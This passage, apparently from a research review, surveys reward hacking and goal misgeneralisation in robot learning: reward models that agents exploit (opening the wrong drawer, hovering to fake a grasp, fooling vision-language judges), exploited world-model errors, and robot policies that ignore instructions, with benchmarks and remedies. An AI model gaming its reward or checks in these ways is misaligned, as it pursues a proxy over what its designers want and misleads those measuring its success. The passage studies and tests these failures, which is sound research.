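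The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, the two-legged running body. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward was 816 for the good agent and 191 for the bad one, so the bad agent's poor performance came from a failure of reinforcement learning. HalfCheetah's true reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

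More comparisons helped in one task but not reliably in others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate at feeding rose from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, the success rate stayed at or below 10% and the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### Irrelevant inputs and missing ones

The true reward in Reacher depends on the offset between hand and target and on the torques. Joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates have no direct effect on it. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features from the reward model's input, the agent performed far better, and its performance got worse as more of them were left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the feature behind the reward model's error was the offset between spoon and mouth, which has to stay in the input.

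Missing information was just as harmful. In one comparison, feeding succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had every relevant feature and 4% when it had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the limited observations were enough to act well, but the reward model could not learn the judge's preferences from them. Camera images may cause both problems, since they contain many irrelevant details and can hide important ones.

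Errors in the comparisons also lowered performance, even when the reward model's accuracy remained high. One simulated judge sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry probabilities and got fewer than 3% of the comparisons wrong, but these errors made the resulting agents much worse.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies for the distribution shift. They added a penalty, estimated by a second network, for entering situations unlike those in the comparisons, but the agents exploited errors in the penalty and did even worse. They also collected new comparisons from the agent over 50 rounds as it learned, and its performance remained poor. They call this test preliminary, and collecting comparisons during training worked for the backflip.

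### Reward confusion in gridworlds

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) use "reward confusion" to mean a reward model's reliance on a feature that is only correlated with the true reward. They study the offline case, in which the reward model learns from a fixed collection of attempts before the agent starts training. They say the standard MuJoCo and Atari tasks cannot easily test for this failure, so they built six gridworld tasks.

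In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the recorded agents walked straight to the goal and stopped there, calm water was a sign of success, although an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal had the same position or colour in 90% of training cases, which could mislead the agent. The researchers tested the agents with the goal in other positions or colours.

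The IMPEC method keeps attempts in a ranked list. The judge compares each new attempt with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Placing a new attempt among 63 ranked ones takes about six comparisons and implies how it compares with all 63. IMPEC also chooses which attempt to rank next by estimating how much knowing its position would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. This favours attempts that plausible versions of the reward score differently, such as one in which the agent stops far from the goal with the water calm.

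The table gives the average true return over five seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava-Position | Usual place of the goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Go to Door | Usual wall of the door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |
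| Fetch | Usual colour of the key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |

Results for ordinary preference learning varied widely because it learned the misleading feature with some seeds but not others. IMPEC helped mostly by making this failure rarer. The evidence is not strong, since there were only five seeds and the method made little difference in the last two tasks. The researchers also kept errors in the comparisons low, and a ranked list may be sensitive to such errors because one wrong answer can misplace an attempt relative to many others.

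### A wrong reward or a wrong policy

A learned reward can fail for much the same reason as a policy does in goal misgeneralisation, but in this case the reward model learns the proxy, and the policy pursues that proxy as it was trained to. Tien and colleagues make the same distinction, under which the spinning arm is a case of reward hacking.

Suppose people compare attempts at Reacher in which the target is always 15 centimetres to the left. Their choices fit a preference for being close to the target and a preference for being close to that spot equally well, so the reward model may learn to reward being close to the spot. An agent trained on this reward will go left even if its own training includes targets everywhere. It will score highly on the training reward, just as it would with a hand-written reward for reaching that spot.

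The remedies differ too. Moving the target during the agent's training can correct a misgeneralising policy, because the reward is right in the new situations. This does not help when the reward model has learned the proxy, because the reward is then wrong in those situations as well. Correcting the reward model would require comparisons in which the target and the left-hand spot are in different places. The policy can still misgeneralise under a correct reward model, so a designer who fixes the reward still has to test for goal misgeneralisation.

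### Rewards computed from pictures

In an early experiment with human judgements, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. According to OpenAI, the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which from the camera's angle looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth. Collecting more judgements would probably not have worked, because the judges were giving the wrong answers.

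By 2023, researchers had begun to replace the human judge with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, which converts an image and a sentence into two vectors that point in similar directions if the sentence describes the image. The reward was the cosine of the angle between them. They used sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo on eight poses.

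A human judge found that the humanoid succeeded in 100% of attempts at five poses, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never succeeded in standing on one leg or crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that standing on one leg may be impossible for a body with round feet. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of the four CLIP models they compared. With the same body and physics, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time in MuJoCo's original colours and 91% in more realistic ones. The study did not settle how reliable such rewards remain when an agent optimises them strongly.

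### Agents that fool newer models

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as a source of reward under strong optimisation. Their agents began with random movements and learned 40 manipulation tasks, most of them in simulators and some on a real arm. The only reward was a model's estimate of progress, based on camera images and a written goal. The researchers compared general models with SOLE-R1, a smaller model they had trained to describe what changed in a video before estimating progress.

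Agents reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with rewards from GPT-5, on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro and on 24 with SOLE-R1. The researchers also compared each model's estimate of progress with the true result. When training with the general models failed, the estimate was usually high and the true result low, so the agents were hacking the reward. When training with SOLE-R1 failed, both were usually low. Its estimates correctly showed that the task was unfinished, but gave the agent too little guidance.

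Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand to find the main cause of each error. The main cause was detecting a success that had not happened in 42% of the errors with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. The two general models sometimes treated a blocked view of an object as evidence that the robot had lifted it, much as the human judges had in 2017. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

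SOLE-R1's training videos showed robots making mistakes and recovering, as well as performing skilfully. When the researchers removed the real failures and kept only the skilled videos and reversed clips of them, reward hacking increased substantially. Agents learned to hover near an object or line up with it, which looks like the moment before success. This fits the results with the spinning arm and the spoon, where the comparisons also lacked the behaviour the agent later found.

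### Does accuracy predict good training?

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in three simulated robot-arm tasks with reward models of varying quality. The reward models' accuracy on new attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' later success. This seems to contradict the idea that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well policies trained with it will perform.

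Two differences from the Tien experiments could explain this. Lee and colleagues included the base model before any training on the task, so accuracy varied much more than among reward models that all get over 90% of comparisons right. Their policies had also learned from demonstrations first and already did roughly the right thing, so optimisation may have been less likely to lead to strange behaviour than if they had started from random movements.

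The ranking also held on a real robot arm in two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The starting policy succeeded in 5% of trials on the first task and 10% on the second. Training on a person's verdicts raised these rates to 75% and 90%. Training with the researchers' own reward model, RoboReward 8B, raised them to 50% and 80%. Training with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had been less accurate on the researchers' benchmark of 2,831 recorded attempts, raised them to 10% and 45%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials.

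A reward model can do well on average and still make one kind of error often. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller version of RoboReward frequently gave the top score when a robot had picked up the wrong object. This ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Their model, Robometer, learned partly from comparisons between videos, including videos of a robot correctly following a different instruction. With Robometer as the reward, a real robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

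### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a robot policy in MuJoCo to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy had already learned from demonstrations and received a new observation before each short burst of movement. As a control, they ran the same training with the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward. The table shows the changes in percentage points from initial rates of 17.2% for success and 14.1% for wrong-drawer failures.

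| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The robot's skilful opening of the wrong drawer is unlikely to be goal misgeneralisation, although it looks like it. In the control, the same policy was given the same training with a correct reward, and its rate of wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Because success went up, the case fits the strictest definition of reward hacking only if the designers also care about leaving the other drawers shut.

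Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The usual checks would not have revealed this problem, because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores and penalises departures from the starting policy. At the optimum, the probability of each attempt is proportional to

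starting probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose for illustration that β is 0.5 and that every attempt gets the average score for its type. The share of successes then rises from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because most of the attempts they replace score much lower.

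This suggests a check before training. Designers run the starting policy, label its failures and see whether failures involving the wrong object score higher than the attempts they would replace. The check was correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In a task with a target cube and a similar decoy, they predicted that training would make the policy stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

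The researchers also found a fix for training in a simulator. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer, so a robot that had opened the wrong drawer got no credit for it. In the cube arrangement where the problem had occurred, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

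The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained drawer policies without further training, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures were 8% for the starting policy, 24% after training with Robometer and 11% after training with the repaired reward, while success was about the same under both rewards. The experiments cover only two tasks, but they are some of the most direct evidence of reward hacking in continuous control from images, because the simulator recorded what the robot did independently of the reward.

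### Training inside a learned simulator

Some researchers now replace the simulator with a neural network called a world model, which predicts the images that a robot's camera would record after each action. A policy can then practise without a real robot. Errors in these predictions resemble the physics bugs that Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited. *WoVR* (2026) describes how a world model can generate a plausible video of a success that the robot's actions would not produce. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a score for how likely a predicted video is to be false, so that such videos can count for less in training.

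Exploiting these errors does not always ruin the policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several runs with other world models, policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high predicted rewards, yet many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. In *GroundedDream* (2026), training in a world model with corrected physics raised success on four real-robot tasks by an average of 20 percentage points over the starting policy. Training in the uncorrected model raised it by 8 points, so the model's errors reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it.

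## Tests of robot policies trained on demonstrations

The robot policy that learned to open the wrong drawer had learned from demonstrations before it received any reward. Many robot policies learn only from demonstrations. People guide a robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and a neural network then learns to reproduce the commands. These policies can also do the wrong thing skilfully, for instance by picking up a familiar object when the instruction names another.

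### How a policy learns to ignore its instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually make one by training a vision-language model further on demonstrations. At each moment of a recorded demonstration, the model predicts the next short burst of commands from the images and the instruction. In one version of π0.5, a widely tested VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, a burst lasts one second and has 15 steps, each with seven numbers for the arm's joints and one for the gripper.

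Training reduces the difference between the predicted commands and the recorded ones. A simple measure of that difference is

error = (1/K) × Σ |âₖ − aₖ|

where K is the number of steps in the burst, aₖ is the recorded command at step k and âₖ is the predicted one. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. The error depends only on how closely the policy copies the demonstrator, and not on whether the robot would complete the task.

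Suppose every demonstration in one kitchen scene shows the arm putting a bowl on a plate, always with the same instruction. The image alone then determines the arm's commands, so a network that ignores the instruction can have as low an error as one that uses it. The same holds for a dataset of different scenes and instructions if each scene always appears with the same task. The two networks behave differently only in a distinguishing situation, such as the familiar kitchen with a request to move the cup.

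Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | action, image)

The first factor is how likely an action is in such a scene regardless of the instruction, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If the first factor is 99 times as high for the bowl as for the cup, the second must be more than 99 times as high for the cup as for the bowl before the arm is more likely to reach for the cup. Training in scenes that each have only one task does little to teach the network such a strong second factor.

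Fang and colleagues tested policies without any instructions in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. One policy, π0.5, still succeeded in 68%, 57% and 72% of attempts in three of LIBERO's four standard groups of tasks. In the fourth group, where ten tasks share one scene, it succeeded in only 10%, which is what a policy would score if it did the same task every time.

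The idea that a policy trained on demonstrations can learn the wrong cue goes back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) conclude from it that matching an expert's actions does not establish which evidence should control them. In their example, which involves no language, the robot in successful demonstrations always lifts its arm after closing its gripper, so a policy can learn to lift after closing rather than after grasping something. When they made a robot running a fine-tuned π0.5 close its gripper on nothing, it still lifted its arm in 82% of 50 trials.

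### Whether this is goal misgeneralisation

These policies copy demonstrations and receive no reward, so the term "goal misgeneralisation" applies to them only by extension. Robotics researchers usually call the problem shortcut learning.

The argument for extending the term "goal misgeneralisation" to these policies is that their failures have the same structure as the one in CoinRun. The demonstrations were correct, as the reward was in CoinRun, and two rules would have produced the same behaviour throughout training. In a new situation, the policy may competently follow the unintended rule. Shah and colleagues' definition also fits, since it depends only on behaviour and ability.

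One argument against applying the term "goal misgeneralisation" to cloned policies is that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a low reward, and a cloned policy has no reward unless someone adds a measure of success afterwards. A more serious objection is that copying need not involve a goal, because behaviour cloning selects behaviour for its resemblance to a recording rather than for its results, which are what reinforcement learning selects for. A policy that replays a memorised path is closer to a "device" in the sense of Orseau and colleagues than to an agent with a goal.

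The term is therefore most useful where there is evidence that the policy completes the wrong task in changed conditions and that it could have completed the right one. The experiments below differ considerably in how much of this evidence they provide.

### Datasets made of separate pieces

Robot datasets often pair particular scenes with particular tasks by accident. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recorded episodes, combines datasets collected separately, with different robots and in different places. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 of these datasets and found that each varied little internally and that images from different datasets hardly overlapped. In a simulator, they asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three instead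 went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different dataset.

Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as camera position, would be linked to the task in a simple case. If two equally large datasets have no camera positions and no tasks in common, the strength of the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. With one camera position and one task in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks in each, the four entropies are 2 bits each, so C is 8 and the strength is 1/3. Even then, the camera position still reveals which dataset an episode came from, and variety only makes this clue a smaller part of everything that varies. To weaken the clue itself, the datasets have to share camera positions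 or tasks.

The researchers tested this in LIBERO with two groups of demonstrations. Each group had its own range of camera positions, which always appeared with that group's object positions and instructions. After training, they swapped the camera ranges and measured how often the policy succeeded. A person also judged to what extent the policy attempted the task that had gone with the camera position in training.

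The experiments used two smaller models trained from scratch and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which was already trained on a large amount of robot data. When the groups' camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three models relied completely on the camera position and never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. Attempts at the wrong task became rare before the policies began to succeed at the right one, so for a while they did neither well. During that stage, the failure looks more like a lack of skill than a wrong goal.

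More variety in the demonstrations does not help if it creates new links between tasks and incidental features such as camera position. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, one model's success rate in the swapped test dropped to zero.

The researchers tested their remedy, a "bridge" between the groups, on a real arm. π0 had learned one instruction from one camera and a second instruction from another camera. When the researchers gave it the second instruction with the first camera, it carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in 20% of these swapped tests. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, and success rose to 75% with no sign of the shortcut. Generating artificial images of each task from the other camera's position raised success from 20% to 55%.

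The bridge did not include the combinations used in the test. It only paired each camera with two instructions, so the policy had to use the instruction to select the task. Shah and colleagues' fix for CoinRun worked in much the same way.

### High scores that depend on familiar scenes

LIBERO's standard test uses the training tasks, with only small changes to where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a version that can change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, another VLA, all of which score above 90% on the standard test.

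Performance collapsed to 0%, as reported in the paper's summary, for many combinations of policy and change, but not all. With objects in new positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks, where the other two policies scored 0%.

*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) later reported that π0 succeeded in 79% of attempts when the objects looked different and 88% when the instruction was reworded, but only 5% when objects had moved and 21% when the task had changed. The old behaviour is still correct after the first two changes but not after the last two. A policy that ignores its instructions will do just as well when they are reworded, so a high score on that test does not show that it understands language. Zhou and colleagues found that even replacing the instruction with a string of random letters left a policy's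 movements almost unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues also tested policies with the target missing. When the salad dressing was removed, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When alphabet soup was put in its place, the robot picked up the soup. They interpret this as memorised movement. The reach for the empty spot is ambiguous, though, because the policy might only be able to replay the recorded path, or it might reach that spot from any starting pose, as if the spot were its goal. Starting the arm from unfamiliar poses would help to distinguish these explanations.

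Two other benchmarks mostly measure robustness. One, LIBERO-Plus, which Senyu Fei and co-authors introduced in 2025, includes changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise. Moving the camera cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, from 95% to 10%, but changing the background only cut it to 94%, according to figures in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

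*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and distracting text in the instruction. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The goal stayed the same in every test and the benchmark counts only success, so its scores do not show whether a failing policy was pursuing a different goal or could no longer see or move properly.

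### Counting what the robot does instead

Fang and colleagues' own benchmark, LIBERO-CF, makes this distinction easier. It keeps the layouts of familiar LIBERO scenes and gives the robot a new instruction that it could carry out there. The benchmark has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks whose targets were only background objects in training.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object from the usual one.
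- CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

The researchers measure a grounding rate and a success rate. The grounding rate is the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. The success rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task. They also calculate both rates for the old training task, which the instruction doesn't ask for. The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent.

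| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The last column serves as a proxy return. π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the requested one, which is some of the clearest evidence that a robot policy can stay competent while doing something other than what it was told to do.

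Choosing the wrong object explains only some of the failures. π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of attempts (its grounding rate) but finished the task in 13%, so it often failed even after finding the right object. If Fang and colleagues had counted only successes, they could not have distinguished these failures from those in which the robot went straight to the old object.

Another test removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Averaged over the three policies, the grounding rate rose from 39% to 64% and the success rate from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore follow many of these instructions, but had gone to the old target instead when it was present. Removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, which may account for some of the improvement.

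### Steering a frozen policy

Gökmen and colleagues tested whether a policy that goes to the wrong object still has the skill to handle the right one. They left the policy's weights unchanged and pushed its movements towards the right object.

π0.5 produces each burst of commands by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. The researchers added a small push to the network's internal representation of the burst at every step:

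h ← h + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₆₄b₆₄

Here h is the internal representation, each b is a fixed direction in which h can be pushed, and each α is the strength of that push. A program learned the 64 directions from existing demonstrations without labels. It searched for directions that each had the same effect in different scenes but different effects from one another. The researchers then measured how pushing h in each direction moved the gripper. The movement was typically almost 3 centimetres.

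While the robot works, someone has to supply a target position. On the real arm, a person clicked on the camera image or pressed direction keys, or a vision-language model pointed at the object. In the main simulated tests, the simulator supplied the position. The simpler version of the method picks the direction that best matches the required move and sets its strength to

α = (d · m) / ‖m‖²

where d is the required move and m is the direction's measured effect. If the gripper should end up 6 centimetres further left and one direction moves it 3 centimetres left, the strength is 2. The more powerful version combines all 64 directions and adjusts their strengths twice to bring the predicted end of the movement closer to the target. The table gives its results with π0.5, as success rates except for the real arm, where a partial success counts as half.

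| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 62 held-out LIBERO tasks | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | 26.6% | 45.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, task changed | 26.0% | 52.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects look different | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 96.4% | 84.1% |
| RoboLab, 120 simulated tabletop tasks | 26.4% | 33.1% |
| Real arm, ten tasks | 32% | 79% |

On the real arm, the unsteered policy often took the nearest object or another wrong one. When asked for the furthest of several cups, it scored 0% over six trials without steering and 62% over eight with it. Counting only complete successes, the overall rate rose from 28% in 47 trials without steering to 67% in 45 trials with it. One of the researchers scored the trials knowing which method the robot had used. Biased scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the exact figures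 are uncertain.

The wrong choices were also consistent. In one simulated scene, the researchers told the policy to pick up a particular pack of butter and ran it 32 times, each time with a different set of random numbers. It picked up another object every time. With steering, it picked up the right pack in 26 of the 32 runs.

Steering controls only the position of the gripper, so its angle, the grasp and the release still come from the policy. A policy that completes a task when steered must therefore have kept those skills. Random pushes of the same size as the learned ones left success on the 62 tasks at 4.9%, so the learned pushes did not help merely by disturbing the robot.

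In another control experiment, a simple controller moved the gripper in a straight line towards the target and handed over to the policy 8 centimetres away. This raised success on the 62 tasks to 16.7%, close to the 20.6% from steering, so getting the gripper near the target accounts for most of the gain on these tasks. The straight-line controller did worse than the unsteered policy on LIBERO-PRO and RoboLab, probably because it ignored obstacles and the best angle of approach.

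### Why steering cannot add new motions

Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering only makes the policy choose differently among motions it already has. They prove that the probability of a burst of commands a after steering is

p_steered(a) = p(a) × f(a)

where p(a) is its probability without steering and f(a) is a finite factor that depends on the pushes. If p(a) is zero, the product is zero too, so steering cannot produce a burst that was impossible before.

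The proof assumes that the refinement is continuous and that the strengths do not depend on the random starting numbers. The real policy refines in ten separate steps, and the more powerful version of steering adjusts the strengths based on the starting numbers, so the proof does not strictly cover either.

Even where the theorem applies, it rules out little, because refinement of this kind gives at least a tiny probability to practically every possible burst, including ones unlike any demonstration. For 205 recorded failures, the researchers estimated how likely the policy was to end its movement within 2 centimetres of the target if it started again from new random numbers. The median estimate was about 1 in 10²², so it would be a stretch to say that the policy "has" such a motion.

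A better reason to think that the motions are familiar is that, when training the directions, the researchers penalised any whose effects departed from the patterns of movement in demonstrations. A policy that has often reached to the left and often reached for cups can then be pushed to reach for a cup on the left, but pushes that only affect the gripper's position will not teach it to turn a knob if it has never turned one.

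### What the remaining failures imply

Steering removed about 70% of the shortfall on the real arm, but only about 16% of the failures on the 62 LIBERO tasks, even though the simulator supplied the correct target. The researchers chose those tasks because π0.5 usually fails at them. Many require the robot to open drawers, turn on a stove or fit a book into a narrow compartment, not just reach the right place. Some of the remaining failures are therefore probably failures of capability.

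Other failures may come from steering itself. In the two LIBERO-PRO tests where the policy already did well, steering lowered its success rate by more than 12 percentage points. A failure under steering therefore doesn't prove that the policy lacked the skill. The tasks that the policy fails on its own but completes when steered are the better candidates for goal misgeneralisation, because it is capable of doing them.

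Steering also does not test whether the policy can work out which object the instruction means, because the target comes from outside. Success with steering shows that the motor skill survived, but steering would help a policy that cannot match the word "butter" to an object just as much as one that can but goes elsewhere.

Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and none, one or two demonstrations of the alternatives. On one alternative, putting a cup in a basket, the robot failed all ten trials with no demonstrations, succeeded twice with one and succeeded eight times with two. By Shah and colleagues' test, such rapid learning suggests that the policy already had much of the ability, but there is no comparison with a network trained from scratch, and performance on the other three alternatives improved less steadily.

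### Remedies at three stages

Several groups proposed remedies in 2026. Three of these remedies act at different stages, and their developers tested each one on π0.5. The success rates come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Stage | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | While the robot acts | LIBERO-CF | 13.2% | 21.7% |
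| Task scrubbing | Training method | Swapped camera positions | 0% | 28% |
| PerturBot | Training data | Real pick-and-place | 42% | 84% |

Counterfactual Action Guidance, from Fang and colleagues, predicts each burst twice, once with the instruction and once from the images alone. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_images + ω × (a_instruction − a_images)

with ω set to 1.5 for π0.5. Suppose the images alone would move the gripper 4 centimetres to the right, towards a familiar cup, and adding the instruction reduces this to 1 centimetre. The formula gives 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, so the gripper moves slightly to the left instead. The best results came from training a second network to make the prediction from images alone. Using the original policy with its instruction removed needs no extra training, but raised success only to 16.8%.

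This method receives no outside information about the target's position. It can help only if the instruction already shifts the policy's movements in the right direction, so its success suggests that the policy had partly understood the instruction. This complements the steering study, which tested the policy's motor skill but not its understanding of instructions.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) introduced task scrubbing. During training, an extra network is trained to identify the task from the processed image, while the part of the policy that processes images is trained to make this difficult. The visual clue to the task keeps changing, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. With swapped camera positions, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and its rate of attempting the wrong task fell from 99% to 0%. The method worked less well on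 π0.5. The policy from one of three training runs still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time, and the average success rate with the original camera positions fell from 66% to 45%.

PerturBot, from Liu and colleagues, changes the demonstrations in three ways. It inserts distracting objects into images from the robot's wrist camera, placed so that the recorded movement stays correct. It also adds detailed descriptions of what the robot is doing, and pieces of random and failed movements labelled with what they show. Each change helped on its own, and all three together doubled success over 50 arrangements of objects. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations only raised success from 42% to 48%, which fits Xing and colleagues' argument that more data with the same correlations does not remove a shortcut.

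Liu and colleagues also checked that their robot had not learned to ignore what it saw. It mistakenly grasped a distracting object in 20% of trials, down from 68%, but still picked that object in 90% of trials when they asked for it. Removing the wrist camera reduced mistaken grasps further, to 12%, but the robot then found the requested object in only 48% of trials.

### Where the results conflict

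Corrections made while the robot acts have had mixed results. Fang and colleagues report that theirs raised success on a real robot by an average of 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tried a related correction, called negative guidance, and success rose only from 42% to 46%, well within the margin of error for 50 trials. The methods may differ in important details, and the robots had learned from different data. Such a correction amplifies the instruction's effect on the policy, so it can do little if that effect is small.

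Researchers also disagree about how much the training data cause shortcuts. Xing and colleagues attribute shortcuts mainly to the structure of the dataset, but Gerigk and colleagues got very different results from different models trained on the same demonstrations. When the camera positions differed most, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of swapped tests, while a smaller model, SmolVLA, never did. However, SmolVLA completed the right task in only 10% of these tests, so it avoided the wrong goal but lacked the skill to reach the right one reliably. As in the games that compared colour with shape, the data allowed a shortcut, and whether the policy learned it depended partly on the network.

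Results conflict most sharply on attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs different parts of its input. Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the images to make policies rely more on language, but π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of swapped tests and π0.5 in 79%. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to direct its visual attention to the robot and the relevant objects. Success rose from 58% to 85% in a coffee-making task with unfamiliar clutter on the table.

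The two results are compatible because the methods and tests differed. Gerigk and colleagues reduced the total attention to images, while Sun and colleagues redirected it within the image. Sun and colleagues' tests added irrelevant objects but never changed the goal, so a policy that ignored its instruction could do well on them if clutter did not distract it. The improvement therefore shows greater robustness, but it does not show whether the policy would follow a different instruction in the same scene.

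## Why these tasks are hard to use as tests for reward hacking

Tests for reward hacking can be as hard to interpret as the tests of robot policies. A clear test requires researchers to know the true return and the agent to find the flaw in the reward without losing its skills. Both are hard to arrange in standard physics tasks and image-based games.

### There may be no goal apart from the reward

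HalfCheetah's reward is forward speed minus a penalty on effort. The task has no purpose beyond this formula to compare it with. If a cheetah learned to slide quickly on its back, a researcher could not tell from the task whether this was a hack or a good solution.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested reward-hacking detectors in 15 environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo tasks. For the locomotion tasks, a panel chose a goal from outside the tasks, "energy efficiency", as the true objective.

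The choice is partly justified, since people who build walking robots care about energy. But the standard reward already includes effort, so the panel's objective mainly changes how much effort counts. Suppose one gait reaches a speed of 6 for 3 units of effort, and another reaches 4 for 1 unit. If the reward is speed minus a tenth of the effort, the fast gait scores 5.7 and the slow one 3.9. Under the panel's objective, speed per unit of effort, the fast gait scores 2 and the slow one 4. An agent that learns the fast gait would therefore look like a reward hacker, even though it did what the task rewards.

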